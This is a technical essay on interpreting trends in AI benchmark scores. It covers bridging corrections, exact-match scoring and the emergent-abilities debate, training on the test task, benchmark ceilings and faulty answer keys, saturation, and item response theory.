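A tester who wants to measure a model's best performance might report the score from the best prompt instead of the mean, but the best score rises with the number of prompts tried. If τ is 2 points, the best of 100 prompts will beat the best of ten by about 2 points on average. A series of best scores can therefore rise because developers try more prompts.

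The tester should also count the answers the parser could not read and check a sample by hand. A high count, or one that differs greatly between models, means the scores partly measure formatting.

### The bridging correction

When the setup has to change, an old model can link the two parts of the series. The tester runs the old model under the new setup, takes the difference between its two scores, and subtracts that difference from all later scores. In this example, the setup changes after release 3:

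| Release | Old setup | New setup | Published series | Corrected series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 43% | – | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 46% | 54% | 46% | 46% |
| 4 | – | 57% | 57% | 49% |
| 5 | – | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 6 | – | 63% | 63% | 55% |

Published scores rise by 3 points at each release except release 4, where they rise by 11. Release 3 scores 8 points higher under the setup used for release 4, so the change of setup accounts for 8 of the 11 points. Subtracting those 8 points leaves a gain of 3 points at every release, and the apparent volatility falls from 3.2 points to zero.

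The corrected gain also has measurement error. At release 4, it is the difference between two scores under the new setup, 57 − 54 = 3 points. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about −1 to 7 points. Running both models on the same questions, with several prompts, narrows the interval.

A single old model is also a risky bridge, because a new setup rarely affects all models equally. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured this for a change of grader. They compared a parser with a language-model grader that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time, using 36 models and 15 tasks. The parser failed in two ways: it could not find the answer, or it found a correct answer and did not recognise it. These are the changes in score that it caused for four of the models:

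| Model | Multiple choice | Open mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.2 points | −12.0 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | −23.8 points | −10.3 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.1 points | −10.8 points |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 points | −30.4 points |

Suppose a multiple-choice series switches from this parser to the better grader. A tester who uses Qwen 3 32B to link the old and new scores would subtract 24 points from every later score, while one who uses Gemma 3 27B would subtract nothing. The 24-point adjustment could make steady progress look like a sharp drop.

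Several old models from different developers make a better bridge. Suppose releases 1, 2 and 3 in the example gain 5, 11 and 8 points under the new setup. The average gain is still 8, but the standard deviation is 3. Release 4's unmeasured shift may differ from that average, so its estimated score of 49% under the old setup has a standard error of about 3 × √(1 + 1/3), or 3.5 points, before counting any other error. Running release 4 under the old setup as well would measure its shift directly.

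If only the grader has changed, the tester can re-mark saved answers without running any model again. This gives every old model a score under the new grader, so no bridge is needed. Testers therefore have good reason to keep the full answers, especially since developers withdraw old models from service.

Subtracting a fixed number of points also works badly near the ceiling. The 8-point shift from 46% to 54% is 0.32 units on the logistic curve with a discrimination of 1. On that curve, a score of 97% under the new setup corresponds to about 96% under the old one, whereas subtracting 8 points would give 89%. When the scores in a series cover a wide range, the tester should therefore choose a scale first and make the bridging correction on it.

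## Undoing scoring rules that turn gradual gains into jumps

The choice of scale also matters far below the ceiling when a test uses exact-match scoring, which is one kind of thresholded scoring. Thresholded scoring counts an answer only if it meets a fixed standard, so a software repair that passes nine of its ten checks still fails. Graded scoring gives partial credit, for example for the share of digits that are right.

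Suppose a correct answer takes L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. The chance of getting all of them right is:

exact-match score = p^L

The table shows a task with 20 steps and a series in which every release halves the step error.

| Release | Step error | Steps right (p) | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 1% |
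| 2 | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% |

Each of the three releases halves the share of steps the model gets wrong. Progress seems to slow when measured by the share of steps right, which gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, but the exact-match score climbs from almost nothing to 60%, which looks like a breakthrough.

The surge comes from the exponent. A small relative gain in p produces a relative gain in the score about L times as large. On a 20-step task, a 1% gain in p raises the score by 22%, slightly more than 20% because the gains compound. For example, when p rises from 95% to 95.95%, the score rises from 36% to 44%.

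A longer task delays the surge without making it much steeper. With 200 steps instead of 20, the first four releases all score below 1%, and the next three score 8%, 29% and 53%. On any long task, halving the step error adds at most about 25 points. For a score to rise from 12% to 62% in one release, the step error would have to fall by a factor of more than four, so the scoring rule alone would not explain such a rise in a series where the error usually halves with each release.

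The scoring rule also affects the apparent gap between competitors. If one firm is always one release behind another in this series, the gap in their exact-match scores first widens and then narrows, while the gap in correct steps narrows throughout. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the choice of metric can produce this kind of convergence or divergence.

### When the steps are not independent

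The formula gives the wrong score when steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half the questions and 81% on the other half. Its average is 90%, so the formula gives a score of 12%, but the actual score is 42%, almost all of it from the easier half. If the steps in an answer always succeeded or failed together, the exact-match score would equal p and there would be no surge.

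One mistake can also lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs by AI agents for cases in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. Roughly 20% of failures on the assistant test GAIA fitted this pattern, as did 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household test ALFWorld. These extra mistakes don't lower an exact-match score, because the first uncorrected one has already made the answer wrong. But they lower the share of steps that are right, so a tester who estimates p from that share will predict too low a score.

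Agents can also correct their mistakes. If a model with a 10% step error learns to catch and fix three-quarters of its errors, the effective step error falls to 2.5% and the score jumps from 12% to 60%. That jump would reflect a real new ability, even if the model's first attempt at each step was no better than before.

### The claim that emergent abilities are a mirage

The best-known dispute about thresholded scores concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, so further scaling might produce more of them.

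In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that scoring rules had created most of the reported cases of emergence. They used the p^L formula to show how a smooth fall in the error on each token could produce a sharp rise in accuracy. They acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent, as the formula assumes, but its curves still resembled the published ones.

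Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to get the correct answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly.

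Small test sets made the jumps look sharper. A test with 100 questions can't record a score between 0% and 1%, so weak models often score zero. Release 1 in the table has a true score of 1.2%, but it would get every question wrong on 31% of such tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

They also reviewed claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and zero otherwise. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used these two metrics. A second test avoids this problem by changing the metric on the same tasks. The LaMDA models' sudden gains on some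 tasks under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Larger networks reconstructed small photographs with steadily less error. When they instead counted the photographs each network reconstructed with error below a fixed threshold, the score rose sharply at a certain network size. They got a similar jump in character recognition by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a sequence correctly.

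These experiments show that scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump, but not that it caused every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Whether smooth scores predict useful ones

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smooth substitute would be valuable if it could predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He also noted that smooth measures changed suddenly on some tasks. On a task that required writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the loss (which is higher when a model gives the correct text less probability) had a large kink.

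Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compared the problem to learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumping height may rise steadily while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. But Barak did not conclude that all emergence is a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require every step to be right. People often can't break a task into predictable steps before someone has solved it, so a developer might predict a larger model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

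In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the scoring of multiple-choice tests weakens the link between performance and training compute, which is one reason scores are hard to predict. They followed the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final mark, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, the share of questions above that threshold fell to about 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the link further.

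The division matters because a model can give more probability to the correct option and to a wrong one at the same time. If the correct option rises from 1% to 10% while a wrong one rises from 2% to 20%, the first measure shows a tenfold gain, but the model still picks the wrong answer. The Brier score is continuous but did not restore the lost predictability, so a continuous metric can still be hard to forecast.

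Later results partly answer Wei's challenge. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a set of experiments with 25 collections of training text. Likelihood-based scores made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. However, those experiments predicted which text would produce the better model, which is easier than predicting when a score will rise sharply. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted accuracy itself on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. The average error can still be low when predictions are far off on the few tasks where scores jump.

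*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that scaling was irregular more often than not, and that a pattern that held in one experimental setup could fail in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and adds that better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. A forecaster should therefore test a smooth substitute metric on past releases before trusting it.

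### Abrupt changes under smooth scores

If a sudden change remains after a smooth scoring rule replaces a threshold, the threshold cannot have caused it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cases by training more than 30 models and comparing their scores with their training loss. On eight of 12 datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including the knowledge test MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

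On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they used the probability of the correct option, and when they used the Brier score and allowed for guessing. Lower Brier scores are better. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with full confidence scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the question, so only scores below 0.75 count as evidence of ability. This weakens the earlier argument from LaMDA, since a smooth improvement in the Brier score may partly come from guesses that are spread more evenly.

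Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, which is a change of slope rather than a jump. That threshold applies only to their training text and tokenizer, because losses measured on different texts or with different tokenizers are not comparable.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of each of several small models, changing only the random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the copies on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the copies formed two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the most common result changed abruptly, but the share of successful copies mostly rose gradually.

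They found a similar division on MMLU after resetting part of a small Qwen model with 80 different random seeds and training each version further. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so part of the division came from differences in learning the format rather than in knowledge.

These results matter for a benchmark series because a developer usually releases one model from one large training run. Suppose the chance that a run learns a skill is 20% for one release, 50% for the next and 80% for the third. The expected score rises steadily, but each released model either has the skill or lacks it. The score jumps when a released model first has the skill. That jump reflects a real difference in ability, but which release it appears in depends partly on chance.

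Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced some sudden gains to changes inside models. They studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. At the same time, the models learned attention patterns that determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. Copying the new patterns into the checkpoint before the jump gave it most of the ability. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average.

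*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous sudden changes in several continuous measures. But these studies examine small models, often on a single skill. A benchmark usually covers many skills, and if models learn each one suddenly but at different times, the total score can still rise smoothly.

By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases. Researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears under a different metric, prompt and subset of questions, and whether something inside the model explains it. Real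 jumps do occur, but the small-model evidence doesn't show how often they occur in frontier models.

### Training on the test task

A series can also jump because developers begin preparing models for a type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating because the model need not have seen the actual questions. It may have practised answering multiple-choice questions, or its developer may have chosen training data that raised benchmark scores.

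A study of 56 models found that those trained after November 2023 outscored older ones with the same training compute by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

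Two further experiments support the explanation. Giving only the older models extra practice recreated a gap of about the original size. The researchers also changed the format of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual format, which compares the probability a model assigns to each answer, newer models had no significant advantage. When the prompt listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

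Practice also lowered the training compute at which older models began to beat chance on MMLU, from about 10²² floating-point operations to about 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples, roughly a twentieth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Switching to the Brier score without extra training had not removed the sharp rise, so in this case the extra training mattered more than the change of metric.

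Such a gain is a real improvement for someone who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but it is a measurement error for someone who uses MMLU to track general knowledge, because older models could have gained much of it with a little practice. When older and newer models had equal practice, the apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of compute was about a sixth as large.

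Giving every model in the series equal practice requires permission to train them all, which outside testers seldom have for closed models. Testers can partly make up for this by testing the same knowledge in several formats. If newer models lead in only one format, preparation is a likely cause.

### Rescoring a benchmark series

The best first step is to rescore saved answers. Before looking at the results, the tester chooses a rule for partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed or checks passed, and applies it to every model. For multiple-choice questions, if the developer makes probabilities available, the tester can divide the probability of the correct option by the total for all options. The tester then needs to compare the result with the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options.

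If only the exact-match scores survive, the tester can sometimes reverse the scoring rule. Taking logarithms of the p^L formula gives:

−ln(score) = L × (−ln p) ≈ L × (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the average number of wrong steps per answer. In the 20-step series, −ln(score) falls from 4.5 to 2.1, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, so it roughly halves at every release and the surge disappears. The tester doesn't need to know L, because it cancels in the ratio between two releases. The method does assume that the questions have similar numbers of steps and that the steps are roughly independent. For tests without clear steps, the logistic curve from the first section is a common alternative.

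This transformation works only if the score is above zero. If a model gets 12 of 100 questions right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 7% to 20%, or from 2.7 to 1.6 wrong steps per answer. If it gets none right, the true score could be from zero to nearly 4%. The tester then knows only that the model probably makes more than three wrong steps per answer, and cannot say how much the next release improved.

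The tester should also keep the exact-match score when success in use is all-or-nothing. For example, a proof with one false step does not prove its theorem. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports both kinds of score for models that carry out tasks in a physical or simulated environment. On tasks with more than ten subtasks, several models made substantial progress but completed the whole task far less often. The graded score alone would exaggerate how useful these models are, but it records progress that the success rate largely misses.

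Comparing the versions narrows down what a jump can mean:

| Where the jump appears | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Exact-match score only | Step accuracy may have improved at its usual pace, but users who need complete answers still got a sudden gain |
| Exact-match and transformed scores | The model improved faster than usual, if the assumed scoring rule is right |
| Exact-match and graded scores | The threshold alone did not create the jump, but a new test setup or practice on the task may have |
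| Graded score only | Partial performance improved sharply, but not enough to complete many tasks |
| Original scores, but not after equal practice | The models differed mainly in their preparation for the task |

A forecaster can estimate the trend and volatility on the graded or transformed scale, then convert the forecast back to exact match. In the 200-step example, the first four exact-match scores are all below 1% and give little sign of what comes next. Over the same releases, the step error halves each time, from 20% to 2.5%. If it halves twice more, the formula gives exact-match scores of 8% and then 29%. The forecaster should first check that the formula reproduces earlier exact-match scores, because errors that cluster together, or a new ability to correct them, would make the forecast too low.

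## Finding real jumps hidden by ceilings and averages

A change of scale can explain away a false jump, but it cannot recover information that a score never contained, and scores near 0% and 100% contain little. To convert an error in the score into an error in capability, divide it by the slope of the scoring curve. On a logistic curve with discrimination α, the slope at a score of y is αy(1 − y), so a standard error of s becomes:

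error in θ ≈ s / (αy(1 − y))

The table applies this to a test with 500 equally difficult questions and a discrimination of 1.

| Score | Standard error of the score | Error in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | 0.09 units |
| 95% | 1.0 points | 0.21 units |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 0.45 units |

As scores approach the ceiling, their error bars shrink, but the uncertainty about capability grows fivefold. The same happens near the bottom of the scale, at scores of 5% and 1%.

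In a simple model based on the public code for the ECI, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts an AI model at 161.6 points on the index, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4, and that margin equals more than three months of progress at the recent pace for reasoning models. The calculation assumes the same error in percentage points at every benchmark score. If the error shrank near the ceiling as it does in the table, the second margin would be about 1.7, still more than double the first.

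Test designers can trade precision for range. *The Benchmark Ceiling* explains that a question separates models best when its difficulty is close to their capability. The 500 equally difficult questions measure a mid-range model with an error of 0.09 units, but the error rises to 0.34 for a model four units stronger. Spreading the difficulties evenly over ten units changes these errors to 0.14 and 0.17, so the test measures today's models less precisely but is better at detecting a leap.

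### Faulty answer keys and lucky guesses

A benchmark's real ceiling is often below 100%, because some answer keys contain mistakes and some tests reject correct work. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. If the unaudited tasks are sound, the ceiling is about 84%.

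Even a test's publisher may badly underestimate the error rate. When models had collectively solved 57% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10%. On that basis, about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some problems that had looked too hard may therefore have gone unsolved because they contained errors.

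Faulty questions also affect rankings. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid. After the test was revised, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. Replacing an old test with a harder one doesn't necessarily help, because a high share of the questions that models get wrong are faulty. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors by the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled.

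Guessing raises the floor in much the same way. Lee gives MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3. After a correction for the 25% that guessing alone would give, the models knew about 10% and 25% of the answers. GPT-3 therefore knew two and a half times as many answers as GPT-2, though its raw score was only a third higher. Lucky guesses also add noise. If a model knows 7% of the answers on a 500-question test, the estimate of that share is more than twice as uncertain as it would be without guessing.

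If γ is the score from guessing and c is the real ceiling, the logistic curve gives:

capability above the test's difficulty = (1/α) × ln[(y − γ) / (c − y)]

Suppose a model scores 90% on a four-option test and its successor scores 93%. The size of the true change depends heavily on the assumed ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Gain in θ, with α = 1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 units |
| 95% | 1.0 units |
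| 94% | 1.4 units |
| 93.5% | 2.0 units |

A 3-point gain may therefore reflect a much larger improvement, but a one-point error in the estimated ceiling can also make a jump appear where there was none. Epoch AI makes a similar correction before calculating the ECI, rescaling each test so that guessing scores zero and the highest achievable score is one.

Some models also score above the supposed ceiling. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, yet the best score has reached 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that miss parts of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. Memory can also help a model pass broken tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew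 on knowledge of the software's release notes. A forecaster should repeat the calculation with several ceilings and distrust any jump that appears with only one of them.

Finding the faulty questions is a better remedy where experts have time to check them. If a test measures one ability, stronger models should do better on every question. Truong and colleagues flag questions that break this pattern, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions they checked. Land (2026) used a related method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* and found that 81% of flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. However, a valid question can also break the pattern if it needs a separate skill, so deleting flagged questions without checking them could remove the ones on which a new kind of model stands out.

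### Gains that disappear in an average

A leap from 0% to 80% on one of 20 equally weighted tasks raises the average by only 4 points, which could easily look like ordinary progress. An average can also hide a general speed-up. If ten of the 20 tasks reach their ceilings and gains on the other ten double, the average keeps rising at its old pace.

Publishing the task scores solves this problem but produces more false alarms. Even if nothing unusual has happened, there is a 37% chance that at least one of 20 independent gains will exceed its trend by two standard errors. Raising the threshold to 2.8 standard errors reduces the chance to 5%. With 25 questions per task, that threshold is about 40 points for a model that scores around 50%, so an 80-point leap would still stand out but a 30-point one would not.

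Averages over repeated attempts also hide how often a model fails at least once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The Google researchers ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% under this stricter rule.

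If the answers were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right 61% of the time. The actual figures are higher because models often fail the same question repeatedly. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model missed on all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

The stricter rule makes differences near the ceiling easier to see. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind under the stricter rule. But requiring 16 correct answers sets a threshold, which magnifies gaps just as exact-match scoring does, and the error bars grow too. Based on the published intervals, the first gap is about four standard errors and the second is six or seven, so the stricter rule improves precision, but by much less than the fourfold increase in the gap.

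Category scores show where a new model has improved. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-try average rose by 7.7 points. These are the scores under the stricter rule:

| Category | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% | 1.8 points |
| Mathematics and procedures | 70.8% | 83.3% | 12.5 points |
| Vision | 30.5% | 62.4% | 31.9 points |
| Space and position | 33.4% | 74.3% | 40.9 points |

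The spatial category has only 27 families, but the two models' 95% intervals do not overlap. Vision and spatial skills improved far more than the overall average.

These figures don't measure reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. This selection also increases the risk of faulty questions. They removed many during checks, and a later audit found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be correct. But 15 of the 18 models failed one spatial question. The models may share a weakness, or the reviewers may have missed a fault in the question.

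### Treating a limit as a bound

A perfect score shows that a model's capability is above some level, but not how far above. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a model gets all 500 questions right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true score runs from 99.2% to 100%. On the logistic curve with a discrimination of 1, that puts its capability at least 4.9 units above the test's difficulty, with no upper limit. If the previous model was 4 units above it, the new one may have gained about one unit or five.

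A statistical model can use this information without inventing an exact value. Let f(x) be the probability density that it gives to a capability of x, and F(x) the probability of a capability no higher than x. The contributions to the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, are:

- for a score that gives a usable estimate x: f(x)
- for a score at the ceiling, with lower bound b: 1 − F(b)
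- for a score at the floor, with upper bound b: F(b)

Censoring allows for a possible leap without claiming that one happened, but it widens the range of answers. The data don't show how far above b a capability lies, so the estimate depends on the assumed tail of the distribution, and that tail is often what the forecaster wants to learn about.

Leaving out every score above 95% would be simpler, but it would remove large gains more often than small ones. Suppose the last model scored 73%. On the same curve, a gain of one unit takes the next model to 88%, which is kept, while a gain of three units takes it to 98%, which the rule removes. The forecaster would then underestimate how often leaps occur. A range limit is better used to check whether there is enough information. For example, Epoch AI calculates an index for a field only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks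 in that field.

### Harder questions and saved transcripts

Censoring can't show how large a hidden leap was. Testers need harder questions to measure that, ideally added while the best models still fail many of the existing ones. They also need to run older models on the new questions so that newer models' scores have a baseline. The work is expensive. Lee estimates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task for METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, would cost at least $8,000.

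Keeping the questions secret may not extend a test's life. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, but only four were private, so the study could easily have missed one. Larger tests were less saturated, as expected if more questions make it easier to tell top models apart.

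Saved transcripts offer another way to compare models that get everything right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave a judge model pairs of correct solutions to easy questions and used its comparisons to predict how the models would perform on harder ones. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline using only the saturated scores.

That baseline was weak because it assumed no progress, assigning every new model the average capability of models from the previous half-year. The method also needs the models' reasoning, which developers often withhold. Without it, errors rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. In tests on earlier periods, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. A method calibrated on older models can therefore fail when a new kind of model brings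 a real jump in capability.

### When testers drop or replace a test

Many testers stop using a benchmark once it is saturated. According to its *GPQA Diamond* page, Vals AI no longer runs that science test on new models. The top three scores there range from 94.7% to 95.5%. Developers also choose which results to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and adds that cost or marketing may also explain such gaps.

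The number of series at risk depends on how saturation is defined. Akhtar and colleagues compared the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with its standard error, and rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. With 10,000 questions, scores of 90% and 87% are almost seven standard errors apart under the usual formula but less than one apart under theirs. Their ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable than their count of saturated ones, because using the full n changed the order little but left only 18% of benchmarks in the same one of five saturation bands.

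Dropping saturated tests makes progress look faster in points. In the earlier example of seven equal steps, scores on the first test rise by an average of 15 points per release, but a forecaster who keeps only scores between 20% and 80% sees two gains of 23 points. The apparent volatility falls from about 7 points to zero because this leaves out the flat parts of the curve.

Switching to a replacement test can make progress falsely appear to accelerate, because scores usually start lower on the new test's curve. In early 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. The table compares the rise in the best scores on the two tests. The last two columns are in log-odds, which equal units of θ on a logistic curve with a discrimination of 1.

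| Test | Best score | Points per month | Log-odds per month | Log-odds per month, with an 84% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months | 7.1 | 0.32 | – |

Progress on the new test looks seven times as fast when measured in points, but is about one and a half times as fast on the log-odds scale after accounting for the ceiling. The remaining difference could come from a real speed-up, a steeper scoring curve, different test periods or an inaccurate ceiling, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from these figures.

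Corrected answer keys cause the same problem. About 43% of the problems in the old FrontierMath's main set had errors, so a model that could solve 80% of valid problems would score about 46% on it and about 80% on a fully corrected version. A chart that joined the two versions would show a 34-point jump even though the model hadn't changed. Epoch AI avoids this by treating the versions as separate benchmarks and using only the new score when a model has been run on both. As with a change of setup, joining an old test to its replacement requires several models that have been run on both.

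## Putting many benchmarks on one scale with item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) can join dozens of tests at once. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and it estimates the capability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. Its simplest form is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

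The question's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as capability. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its capability, a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier, and a 27% chance if it is one unit harder. The log-odds of a correct answer are capability minus difficulty, θ − b. When two models answer the same question, b cancels, so the difference in their log-odds equals the difference in their capability, however hard the question is.

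The two-parameter model adds each question's discrimination, α:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − b)))

One unit of capability now changes the log-odds by α.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty does not change any prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore set the zero and unit by convention, as Epoch AI does by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

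### Linking two models through one benchmark

Suppose testers gave an old model an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model the same medium benchmark and a hard one. We can treat each benchmark as one large question with a discrimination of 1 and set the medium benchmark's difficulty at zero.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 27% | not tested |
| New model | not tested | 73% | 12% |

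On the medium benchmark, the log-odds are −1 for the old model and +1 for the new one, so the models are two units apart. The old model's 95% on the easy benchmark is 2.9 in log-odds, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at −1 − 2.9 = −3.9. The new model's 12% on the hard benchmark is −2 in log-odds, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 1 + 2 = 3. The formula then gives the missing scores, about 2% for the old model on the hard benchmark and 99% for the new model on the easy one.

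The comparison depends entirely on the shared benchmark. If better agent software had raised the new model's score on the medium benchmark from 73% to 83%, the estimated gap between the models would grow from 2 units to 2.6, and the hard benchmark would seem 0.6 units harder. That error would carry over to any model that testers later compared using the hard benchmark.

The example also used an assumed value for the discrimination. If the medium benchmark's true discrimination is 2, the models are only one unit apart. The four scores are not enough to estimate the discrimination, which requires scores from several models on the same tests. If two models differ by 1 in log-odds on a coding test and by 2 on a science test, the science test has twice the discrimination.

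### How question difficulty shapes progress

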